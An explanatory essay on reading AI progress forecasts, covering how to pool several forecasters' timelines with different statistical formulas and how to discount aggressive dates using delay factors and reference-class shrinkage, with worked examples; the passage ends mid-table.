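# Adjusting aggressive AI progress forecasts: how to combine them, discount them and test the result

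## AI timeline forecasts and three ways to read them

An AI timeline forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence will reach a named milestone, such as writing software without human help or doing every job that people do. The most discussed milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at human level. Informed people disagree about the date by decades. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has estimated a 50% chance that all remote work will be automated by 2045. The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two forecasts in *Broad timelines* (2026).

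A reader with no inside knowledge can believe the dates at the fast end of that range, push them later, or set them aside and expect progress to stall. Before choosing, it helps to know exactly what the forecasters claim, which is often less than the headline date suggests.

### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest form is a single date, or two dates close together like Amodei's. A month later, Amodei gave a fuller version: possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. This version attaches different levels of confidence to the earlier and later dates.

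A scenario is a story in which the milestone arrives at a definite time. The best-known one, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes the development of superhuman AI period by period. Scenarios are meant to be concrete, but each depicts one of many possible futures, as Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge.

Other forecasters give either a median with a range or a probability by a certain year. Ord's median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

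People answer these last two forms differently, even though both describe the same curve of probability rising over time. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) and split them at random into two groups. One group gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other gave the chance that it would have arrived by certain fixed years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group's 50% point was 17 years ahead and the second group's was 34. The wording of a question can therefore double the lead time, which is the time between the day of the forecast and the date it names, even without any disagreement about AI.

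### Mode, median and mean

Most timeline forecasts are lopsided, because a milestone that AI has yet to reach can't arrive before today but could arrive many decades from now. The probability is concentrated in the near years and trails off in a long tail, so the mode, median and mean fall on different dates. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. The mean is the average of all the possible dates, weighted by their probability.

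In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, held a forecast for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Ord reports it, the probability curve peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of such AI arriving by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Ord gives no mean, but the probabilities for each US presidential term set a lower bound: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. If each share falls at the earliest possible moment, with the last tenth of the total probability at 2050, the mean is about 2032. The true mean is later, and how much later depends heavily on the tail. Moving that last tenth from 2050 to 2100 adds five years to the mean and doesn't change the median. The median is also safer to compare because there is no finite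 mean if a forecaster allows any chance that the milestone never comes.

On Kokotajlo's numbers, AI progress has a 73% chance of looking late compared with a story set in 2028, the modal year, even if the forecast behind the story is exactly right. Ord observes that most people take a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

This happened to *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to its foreword saying that 2027 was their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the medians for AGI as of April 2025: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for a co-author, Eli Lifland. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2030. Several newspapers measured the change from the old mode, which made the slip look like three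 and a half years, although his median had moved by about two and a half.

The median forecasts of lead author Kokotajlo and his co-author Lifland were already later than the scenario's year, so a reader who discounts the scenario may only be moving to its authors' own views. Measured from April 2025 to the middle of each forecast year, the scenario's lead time was 2.25 years, compared with 3.25 for Kokotajlo's median and 6.25 for Lifland's. Multiplying the scenario's lead time by about 1.4 gives Kokotajlo's median, and multiplying it by about 2.8 gives Lifland's.

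Part of the reason is how people write scenarios. A commenter on Ord's essay compares writing one to planning a project whose listed steps add up to four months but which will realistically take six, because something will go wrong and nobody can predict what.

### What counts as arrival

Two forecasts of "human-level AI" may be about quite different events. In the same 2023 survey, for example, Grace and colleagues asked about two milestones that sound nearly identical.

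The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point at which unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It defined full automation of labour as the point at which, for every occupation, someone could build machines to do the job better and more cheaply than people. The pooled answers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, the corresponding dates were 2037 and 2116.

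That 69-year gap is hard to defend logically. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. The slow pace at which firms and laws change shouldn't explain the difference, because respondents were told in both questions to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, nevertheless describes the second milestone as requiring economic deployment.

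Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. They point out that only the task question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupation question came after several others about particular jobs, including one about an occupation respondents thought would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps picturing a surgeon makes automation feel further off than picturing "every task" does. Someone can accurately cite the same survey for either 2047 or 2116.

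Sarma and colleagues sort such claims by which of three stages they describe. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then becomes part of widely used products, and later affects productivity, employment or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist and economists forecast its effects, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In American factories, two to four decades passed between the adoption of electric power and sector-wide productivity gains, although software spreads much faster than wiring.

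The forecasters with the most aggressive dates now tend to use milestones tied to AI research itself. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Because the forecast is about what happens inside a few companies, unemployment figures would be a poor test of it.

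### Benchmarks and time horizons

AGI forecasts will take years to settle, so much of the evidence about who forecasts well comes from smaller, more measurable targets, such as benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, for example a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. They also note that test questions sometimes leak into the data on which companies train their models.

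METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with a more natural scale, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a person two hours. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that horizons doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months after that. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR had run out of standard tasks long enough to measure their horizons.

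A 24-hour horizon does not mean that AI can replace someone for a day. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives several reasons. The tasks are clearly specified software work, which is probably what AI does best, and writing software is only part of AI research. The human times come from people new to the codebase, and an experienced employee might need as little as a tenth of the time. By METR's rule of thumb, a model at the 50% level always succeeds on about a third of the tasks, sometimes on another third, and never on the rest.

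Still, a forecast stated as a time horizon can be checked later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when different groups expect AI to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2037 among the public and 2028 among superforecasters, who have a proven record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

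### Who makes the forecasts

No experts can simply tell an outsider when AGI will come. There are "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses", as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* puts it.

Company leaders see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones. They also use their predictions to raise money and recruit staff. Their confidence was at a high point in early 2025. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI declared that the company knew how to build AGI, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI three to five years away.

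AI researchers understand the technology, but Grace and colleagues themselves warn that these researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Some past reviews also found that people tend to predict AGI in 15 to 25 years no matter when they are asked, though Sarma and colleagues caution that this finding rests on limited data.

Superforecasters, by contrast, have shown that they can give sensible probabilities for well-defined, short-term questions. But many know less about AI, and their skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

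Modellers such as the AI Futures Project publish their assumptions, so others can challenge them. But leaving out a single assumption can change the forecast substantially. The first model behind *AI 2027* left out the growing difficulty of finding further improvements, and Wiblin reports that including it pushed the dates back by one to two years.

Some sceptics, like Erdil, expect AI to automate most work eventually but think it will take decades. Others think progress has more or less stopped. Sceptics tend to pay attention to how models perform outside demonstrations, in actual workplaces, which the other groups can neglect. They risk mistaking a weakness of this year's models for a permanent one.

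### Three readings of one forecast

The face-value rule uses an aggressive forecast unchanged. If a company leader says 12 months, the reader plans for 12 months.

A moderate discount accepts the forecast's direction but assumes a longer lead time. The delay factor is the actual lead time divided by the predicted one, and the factors discussed here run from 1 to about 3. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) suggests reading company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months.

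According to the stagnation view, AI capabilities will level off soon. This is a claim about what AI can do, which is different from expecting it to affect the economy slowly. Someone can believe that models will keep improving quickly but have little effect on national income for years.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best model has a time horizon of 10 hours on 1 January 2027, and a company leader forecasts 80 hours in 12 months. That would take three doublings, one every four months, which only continues the recent trend.

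| Reading | Date of an 80-hour horizon | Horizon on 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Face-value rule | 1 January 2028 | 80 hours |
| Moderate discount, delay factor 1.5 | 1 July 2028 | 40 hours |
| Moderate discount, delay factor 3 | 1 January 2030 | 20 hours |
| Stagnation view | None in prospect | About 10 hours |

With a delay factor of 1.5, progress runs at two-thirds of the predicted pace, so the horizon doubles twice in 12 months instead of the three times the leader forecast. At the deadline, the horizon is half the predicted figure, which a critic could accurately describe as a 50% miss and a defender as a six-month delay.

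The readings also differ in how soon they can be proved wrong. If the horizon is still 40 hours in January 2028, the face-value rule has missed its date and the stagnation view is hard to defend. A reader who allowed any factor from 1 to 3 can't be proved wrong until January 2030, but only because that forecast is less specific, and a fair comparison must penalize it for that.

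## Combining forecasts from several people

Several people have usually forecast when AI will reach a given milestone, so a reader has to choose whose forecast to start from before deciding whether to believe an aggressive one or lengthen its timeline. Pooling combines their forecasts into one. The right formula for doing this depends on why the forecasters disagree.

### Pooling a single probability

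Suppose three people put the chance that a milestone arrives within a year at 2%, 10% and 40%. The obvious pool is the mean:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The mean here is 17%. Statisticians call the mean of several forecasts, with equal or unequal weights, the linear opinion pool. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces it back at least to a 1961 paper by Stone.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each common formula for combining forecasts gives exactly the right answer. The mean is right when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. In the paper's example, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and an 80% chance if the speaker means the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. The equivalent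 for AI would be three experts with different theories of progress, exactly one of which is correct.

The median of the three forecasts is 10%, and it would still be 10% if the highest forecaster had said 90%. That makes it a good choice when someone on the panel may have misread the question, and taking the median improved accuracy in a large forecasting tournament in 2022. However, the median ignores how far the other two forecasts are from the middle one.

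A third option works with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The pool is their geometric mean:

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and then p = o / (1 + o)

The three forecasts have odds of 0.020, 0.111 and 0.667. Their geometric mean is 0.115, or a probability of 10.3%. Taking the geometric mean is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, so moving one forecast from 1% to 2% raises the pooled log odds about as much as moving it from 50% to 67%. The move from 1% to 2% barely changes a linear pool, which averages the probabilities.

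According to Tammet and colleagues, the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds is exactly right when they are all repeating the same evidence. It is also exactly right for two people with separate evidence who both exaggerate by doubling their log-odds, for instance by turning justified odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1.

When a question has more than two answers, averaging log odds can give different results depending on how the answers are grouped. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), one forecaster gives three outcomes 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. Pooling all three outcomes yields 75%, 15% and 10%, but pooling only "the first outcome" against "anything else" gives the first outcome 68%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* raises this as one of its objections. The problem matters for timelines because dates are easy to group in different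 ways.

If the forecasters have separate evidence and report it accurately, both methods are too timid. Two people who each reach 80% from independent evidence, having started at 50%, should jointly reach 94%. The correct rule multiplies the odds and removes the duplicate copies of the starting probability π, called the prior:

o = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ × ((1 − π) / π)^(n − 1)

The 2%, 10% and 40% forecasts combine to 11% with a prior of 10%, but to 0.15% with a prior of 50%. Forecasters don't agree on a prior for AGI, so nobody can use this rule.

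### Pushing the pool away from 50%

Extremising is a compromise between averaging and multiplying. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which multiplies the log-odds of the pooled probability by a. With a = 2.5, a pooled 70% becomes 89%.

Random error is one of two reasons a combined forecast can be too close to 50%. Someone whose true estimate is 99% can err much further downwards than upwards, so noise pulls the mean, but not the median, towards 50%. The other reason affects the median too. Careful forecasters know that they lack information other people have, so they shade their answers towards 50%. If ten people say 60% for ten different reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons could be far more confident than 60%.

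There is good evidence for this on political questions. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a one-parameter formula on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, and the formula beat several widely used methods. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) attributes the result to differences in what forecasters know. But extremising doesn't always help. Baron and colleagues also found cases where the best value of a was below 1, presumably because the forecasters had been much too extreme.

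Extremising forecasts of AI milestones calls for caution because 50% is not a natural neutral point. With a = 1.5, Baron's formula pushes the pooled 17% above further from 50%, lowering it to 9%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, instead push the average away from the marginal mean, which is roughly the forecast someone would make with no special information. If that forecast were 5% for any one year, 17% would already be high, and extremising should raise it. Without an agreed starting point, nobody can say which way to adjust the forecast. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, also warn that extremising can worsen calibration when forecasters share a biased prior.

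### Weights from track records

It seems natural to give better forecasters more weight. The best-known way to do this is Cooke's Classical Model, which weights each expert's whole probability distribution by the expert's performance, as TU Delft's *3.5.1 Averaging quantiles* explains.

Weighting forecasters by their past accuracy works if they have answered similar questions whose answers are now known, but nobody has such a record on AGI. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight AI researchers should get relative to superforecasters. Short-term AI questions can supply a partial record, but skill at those may not carry over to AGI. Until someone shows that it does, equal weights are a reasonable default.

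### Pooling whole distributions over dates

A timeline forecast is usually a curve, and there are two ways to average curves. A mixture is the curve you get by averaging, for each date, everyone's probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. Quantile averaging instead averages the dates that people give for each percentile.

Imagine two forecasters with bell-shaped curves, one centred on 2030 and the other on 2050, each with a standard deviation of five years. The mixture has two humps. Its variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance between their centres:

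5² + 10² = 125

Averaging the probabilities gives a standard deviation of about 11 years and a 90th percentile in 2054. Averaging the quantiles gives a single peak at 2040, with a standard deviation of five years and a 90th percentile in 2046. Neither forecaster thought 2040 was likely, so this second curve no longer shows their disagreement.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* proves that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles always give the same mean, and that averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. If each forecaster is well calibrated, averaging their probabilities gives a distribution that is too wide, a result that Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, credit to Gneiting and Ranjan. The extra width can compensate when each forecaster is overconfident.

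Studies disagree on whether to average forecasters' quantiles or their probabilities, which gives a mixture of their distributions. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* reports that quantile averaging did better for American growth and inflation forecasts. But Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, examined 49 studies of expert judgement and found that a standard statistical test would reject the accuracy of the quantile average in 28 of them, compared with two for an equal-weight mixture and three for a performance-weighted one. This favours the mixture for AI forecasts, because AI forecasters disagree widely and have never been able to check their calibration on AGI, so they look more like Cooke's experts than like economists who forecast inflation every quarter.

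More flexible formulas can correct a mixture's width. Gneiting and Ranjan's beta-transformed pool, from *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), passes the averaged probabilities through an adjustable curve, but fitting that curve requires past forecasts and outcomes. Cunen and colleagues could do this for the date of the first hard freeze at 103 places in and around Norway because every winter gave them another outcome to compare with the forecasts.

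Quantile averaging also fails if one forecaster thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the milestone never comes, because that person has no 90th percentile to average. The mixture still works, although its 90th percentile may then be "never".

### Three forecasts for Automated Coder

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, gives separate forecasts from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead for Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project published a further update on 10 November.

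| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three percentiles don't determine a curve, so pooling the probabilities takes some assumptions. The calculation below gives each author equal weight and measures lead times from mid-August 2026 to the middle of the named month. For each author, the probability that the milestone arrives within a lead time t is

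F(t) = Φ(ln(t / m) / s)

where m is the author's median lead time and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a lognormal curve, a common choice for the time until an event. The spread s takes one value before the median and another after it, so that the curve passes through all three published percentiles.

Two other probabilities from Halstead provide a partial check on the fitted curve. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists them as 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The curve gives 58% and 76%, which is close enough for this purpose.

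| Pooling method | Pooled median | Pooled 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities (mixture) | September 2028 | January 2047 |
| Geometric mean of odds at each date | August 2028 | July 2035 |
| Mean of dates (quantile averaging) | December 2028 | May 2050 |
| Geometric mean of lead times | October 2028 | March 2042 |
| Median of dates | January 2029 | January 2050 |

The choice of formula hardly affects the median here, since the medians all fall within about five months of each other. But the 90th percentiles are 15 years apart.

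The geometric mean of odds gives the earliest 90th percentile because Kokotajlo is so confident. The fitted odds that the milestone has arrived by July 2035 are about 100 to 1 for Kokotajlo, 3.3 to 1 for Halstead and 2.2 to 1 for Lifland. Their geometric mean is 9 to 1, or a 90% probability. But the 100 to 1 is an extrapolation, since Kokotajlo's last published percentile is in April 2030. Replacing the lognormal with the fatter-tailed log-logistic moves the 90th percentile from the geometric mean of odds to late 2036, but moves the mixture's by only about half a year.

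Extremising would shorten the tail further. With a = 1.5, the geometric pool's median stays in August 2028 and its 90th percentile moves earlier, to March 2032. That is a lot of confidence to get from a formula when two of the three forecasters think there is a serious chance of waiting until well after that date.

Quantile averaging gives a later 90th percentile than the mixture. This is consistent with the bell-curve example, because a curve with lower variance overall can still have later dates at some percentiles. Lifland's 90th percentile is 44 years away, and averaging the dates adds a third of those years to the combined 90th percentile. With these curves, the mixture becomes later than the quantile average only somewhere beyond the 95th percentile.

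Pooling already discounts the most aggressive of the three forecasts, Kokotajlo's. His median is 15 months away and the pooled medians are 24.5 to 29 months away, so pooling stretches his lead time by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9. Applying a further delay factor to the pooled date needs separate evidence.

### What pooling cannot fix

Averaging works by letting errors cancel, and shared errors don't. Suppose n forecasters each make errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

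σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If the forecasters' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is zero and the variance of the average forecast approaches zero as the panel grows. If ρ is 0.5, that variance never falls below half of one person's variance. Averaging three such forecasters reduces the variance as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones, and averaging a hundred reduces it slightly less than averaging two independent ones.

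Nobody has measured ρ for AI timelines, but there are reasons to think it is high. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlate. The three August forecasts are an unusually well-documented case of shared influences. All three authors start from the same model, and Kokotajlo partly defers to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt on how quickly AI's boost to coding speed is growing. The authors also acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

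Kokotajlo is somewhat encouraged that three ways of extrapolating to Automated Coder, from time horizons, coding speed and company revenue, "independently" gave nearly the same date. The agreement is some evidence, but it is weaker than it would be from three separate teams, because the same person guessed the inputs each time and put them through versions of the same model. The wide gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's late dates also doesn't show that their errors are independent, since two people can disagree by decades and still both be wrong about the same thing.

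The choice of panel can matter more than the choice of formula. People who work at the AI Futures Project chose to spend their careers on the possibility of fast AI progress, and a pool of their forecasts summarises that organisation's opinion. Adding an invented fourth forecaster who gives only a 4% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 moves the mixture's median from September 2028 to January 2030. This 16-month change is more than three times the gap between the earliest and latest medians in the table. Surveys of AI researchers can also be skewed, since people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to enter the field.

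A bias shared by the whole panel is worse still, because adding people does not reduce it. If everyone's lead time is too short by a factor of 1.5, every method in the table gives a pooled lead time that is too short by the same factor.

Forecasts can also be too conservative. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. That miss alone is weak evidence of bias, since about one in twenty events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen, but missing in the same direction every year is hard to explain by luck. Mixing these forecasters with more aggressive ones might cancel some of the bias on each side. How much would depend on who was on the panel,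 and only comparing their past forecasts with what happened could show whether it had worked.

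## How to discount a forecast

Pooling forecasts does not remove a bias they share, so a pooled date can still be too early. To correct the date, a reader needs a measure of how far earlier forecasts slipped and a rule for applying that measure to a new one. Different rules can give quite different dates from the same evidence of slippage.

### Delay factor and pace multiplier

If a forecast names a date L years ahead and the event happens after T years, the delay factor is

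d = T / L

The adjusted date for a new forecast is the day it was made plus its lead time multiplied by the delay factor, d. With a delay factor of 1.5, a forecast made in January 2025 for January 2027 becomes January 2028. Someone who reads the same forecast in January 2026 and stretches only the remaining year will get July 2027, which is too early because it assumes that the first year went to plan.

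When the forecast is a probability curve, every percentile's lead time gets the same treatment. If F(t) is the forecaster's probability of arrival within t years, the discounted probability is

F_d(t) = F(t / d)

A delay factor of 1.5 moves Kokotajlo's August 2026 median for Automated Coder from November 2027 to about July 2028, and his 10th and 90th percentiles to about April 2027 and February 2032. On the lognormal curve fitted in the section on pooling, the chance of arrival by November 2027 drops from 50% to about 32%. The 90th percentile is still about nine times as far away as the 10th, so the delay factor does little to correct overconfidence, although it helps if the forecast is too early.

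The pace multiplier compares amounts of progress instead of dates:

m = actual progress / predicted progress

If the pace m is constant, the delay factor d is 1 / m. The 65% pace in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) therefore corresponds to a delay factor of about 1.5.

For a quantity that grows exponentially, progress means growth in the logarithm:

m = ln(Q_actual / Q_start) / ln(Q_predicted / Q_start)

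Suppose a company has revenue of $10 billion, someone forecasts $40 billion in a year, and revenue is $20 billion after that year. Revenue has doubled once when the forecast called for two doublings, so the pace multiplier is a half. If revenue keeps doubling every year, it will reach $40 billion after two years instead of one, so the delay factor will be 2. Dividing the $10 billion gained by the $30 billion predicted would understate the pace as a third and imply a wait of three years.

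Todd admits to having made this mistake with benchmark scores. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. (This breaks down near the top of a benchmark, where scores have no room to double.)

### Four discounts on one curve

A reader can discount a forecast by stretching the lead time, adding a fixed delay, lowering the growth rate, or shrinking the forecast towards what usually happens in similar cases. Applying each method to the same curve shows how much the choice matters.

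The curve here is based on a simple model from Lifland and colleagues that tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months at a constant rate.

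In the team's full model the doublings get faster over time. To imitate that, let growth start at 0.2 doublings a month and rise by 0.01 each month, an invented figure. The number of doublings after t months is then

x(t) = 0.2t + 0.005t²

This reaches 4.25 after 15.3 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that is late November 2027, which happens to match Kokotajlo's own median.

| Discount | Arrival of Automated Coder | Resulting delay factor | Coding uplift in late November 2027 |
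|---|---|---|---|
| None | Late November 2027 | 1 | 20 |
| Fixed delay of three months | Late February 2028 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Growth rate cut to two-thirds | Mid-May 2028 | 1.4 | 8 |
| Lead time stretched by 1.5 | Mid-July 2028 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Shrinkage, with a weight of 0.7 on the forecast and a reference class median of 10 years | Late December 2028 | 1.9 | 5 |

(Shrinkage only gives a date, so the uplift in the last row assumes that the whole curve stretches to fit it. The next part derives the formula.)

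A fixed delay suits an obstacle that comes up once and takes the same amount of time however distant the milestone is. The August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a reader who expects governments to impose a six-month pause could reasonably add six months. That would matter a lot for a 15-month forecast and hardly at all for a 20-year one.

The growth cut and the stretch use the same ratio, two-thirds, but give dates two months apart because growth in this example speeds up with the calendar, as it might if companies kept adding computing power on schedule. Slow progress doesn't postpone that speed-up. If growth speeds up because AI is helping with the research, slow progress postpones the speed-up too, and cutting growth to two-thirds gives the same July date as stretching the lead time. Turning a slow pace into a date therefore requires a view on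 what is driving the acceleration.

The example also shows that d = 1 / m can overstate the delay when progress accelerates. On the stretched curve, the milestone arrives 1.5 times as late as forecast. But in late November 2027 the uplift has made 61% of the predicted doublings, and inverting that gives a delay factor of 1.65. On the curve with slower growth, the pace is two-thirds throughout, and inverting that gives 1.5, but the true delay factor is 1.36.

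A slowdown in the inputs to AI progress pushes forecast dates later. *AI 2027* has AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team also expected training compute and the human workforce to grow more slowly, and allowing for that moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

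### Shrinking towards a reference class

Shrinkage treats a forecast as a noisy measurement and moves it towards the typical result in a reference class, which is a set of similar cases with known outcomes.

It makes sense to do this with the logarithms of lead times, because a one-year error matters much more for a two-year forecast than for a 20-year one, and because a lead time can't be negative. Let R be the median lead time in the reference class, and let τ² be the variance of the log lead times in it. Suppose the log of the forecast, ln L, equals the log of the true lead time plus a random error with variance σ². If both distributions are normal, the best estimate of the true log lead time is a weighted average:

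ln T = w ln L + (1 − w) ln R, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Taking exponentials gives

T = L^w × R^(1 − w)

For a forecast of 2 years, a reference class median of 10 years and a weight of 0.7 on the forecast,

T = 2^0.7 × 10^0.3 ≈ 3.2 years

An ordinary weighted average of 2 and 10 would have given 4.4 years.

The delay factor in this example is 1.6, but shrinkage produces a larger factor for more aggressive forecasts. With the same weight and class, a six-month forecast becomes 15 months, a factor of about 2.5. A ten-year forecast stays the same, and a 20-year forecast shortens to about 16 years. A constant delay factor would instead lengthen every forecast by the same proportion.

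The weight given to a forecast depends on how accurate the forecasts are compared with how much the cases vary. If past forecasts are on record, the weight is the slope of the line that best predicts the log of the actual lead time from the log of the forecast lead time. Without a record, someone has to estimate it.

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) suggests a way to discount a forecast. In its example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of that kind sell 4,000 on average. The publisher expects to be right 80% of the time about which of two manuscripts will sell more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the paper converts the 80% to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, a rough substitute for the correlation between predictions and outcomes. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

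By the same conversion, a weight of 0.7 suits someone who would put 85% of pairs of milestones in the right order. That is a demanding standard, and Kahneman and Tversky warn that experts may overrate their ability to meet it, because hindsight makes past outcomes look more predictable than they were and people remember the cases in which a strong first impression proved right.

A corrected forecast also needs a range. Under standard assumptions, its width is that of the reference class's range multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. A correlation of 0.7 leaves 71% of the width. If the middle 80% of the reference class ran from 2.5 to 40 years, the shrunk forecast of 3.2 years would have an 80% range of about 1.2 to 8.7 years. Few people would choose a range that wide unprompted. In the studies Kahneman and Tversky cite, the truth typically fell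 outside people's 98% ranges more than 25% of the time.

Shrunk forecasts almost never predict anything exceptional, and an expert might object to them for that reason. Kahneman and Tversky accept this limitation, but reply that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many others. That is a good answer for a publisher with hundreds of books. It is less convincing for AGI, because AGI arrives once and being unprepared for an early date could do far more harm than preparing too soon. Someone preparing for AGI should probably plan around the early part of the range as well as the corrected median.

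Finding a reference class is the harder problem. The ten-year median above is invented, and there are no past AGIs from which to calculate a real one. Kahneman and Tversky describe predicting the date of a cure for leukaemia as an "essentially unique" problem. For some such problems, they suggest comparing a different quantity. For example, new products may be too different to compare by cost, but the percentages by which they went over budget are easier to compare. Similarly, the delay factors of past AI forecasts could form a reference class even though the milestones have little in common.

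### Official uplifts for project schedules

Governments already correct construction schedules this way. The method, called reference class forecasting, replaces a planner's guess about what might go wrong with the record of what happened to similar projects.

Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, publishes percentages to add to estimates of how long projects will take. Its *Optimism Bias* gives starting figures of 4% for standard buildings, 39% for non-standard buildings and 54% for equipment and development, a category that includes software and "leading edge projects". These figures are the average overruns in a study of past projects, so many projects overran by more, although the guidance labels the figures upper bounds. The system is still in use, and *Examples of appraisal calculations* (HM Treasury, 2026) says organisations should base the adjustment on their own evidence and use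 the generic figures only if they have none.

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg produced the first set of uplifts for transport, covering construction costs, in *Procedures for dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004). The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) added schedules. It defines schedule overrun as the actual duration divided by the estimated duration, minus 1, so the delay factor is the overrun plus 1. The table converts to delay factors the 2020 figures for estimates made at the final business case, when the decision to build is made.

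| Project type | Number of projects | Median delay factor | Mean | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
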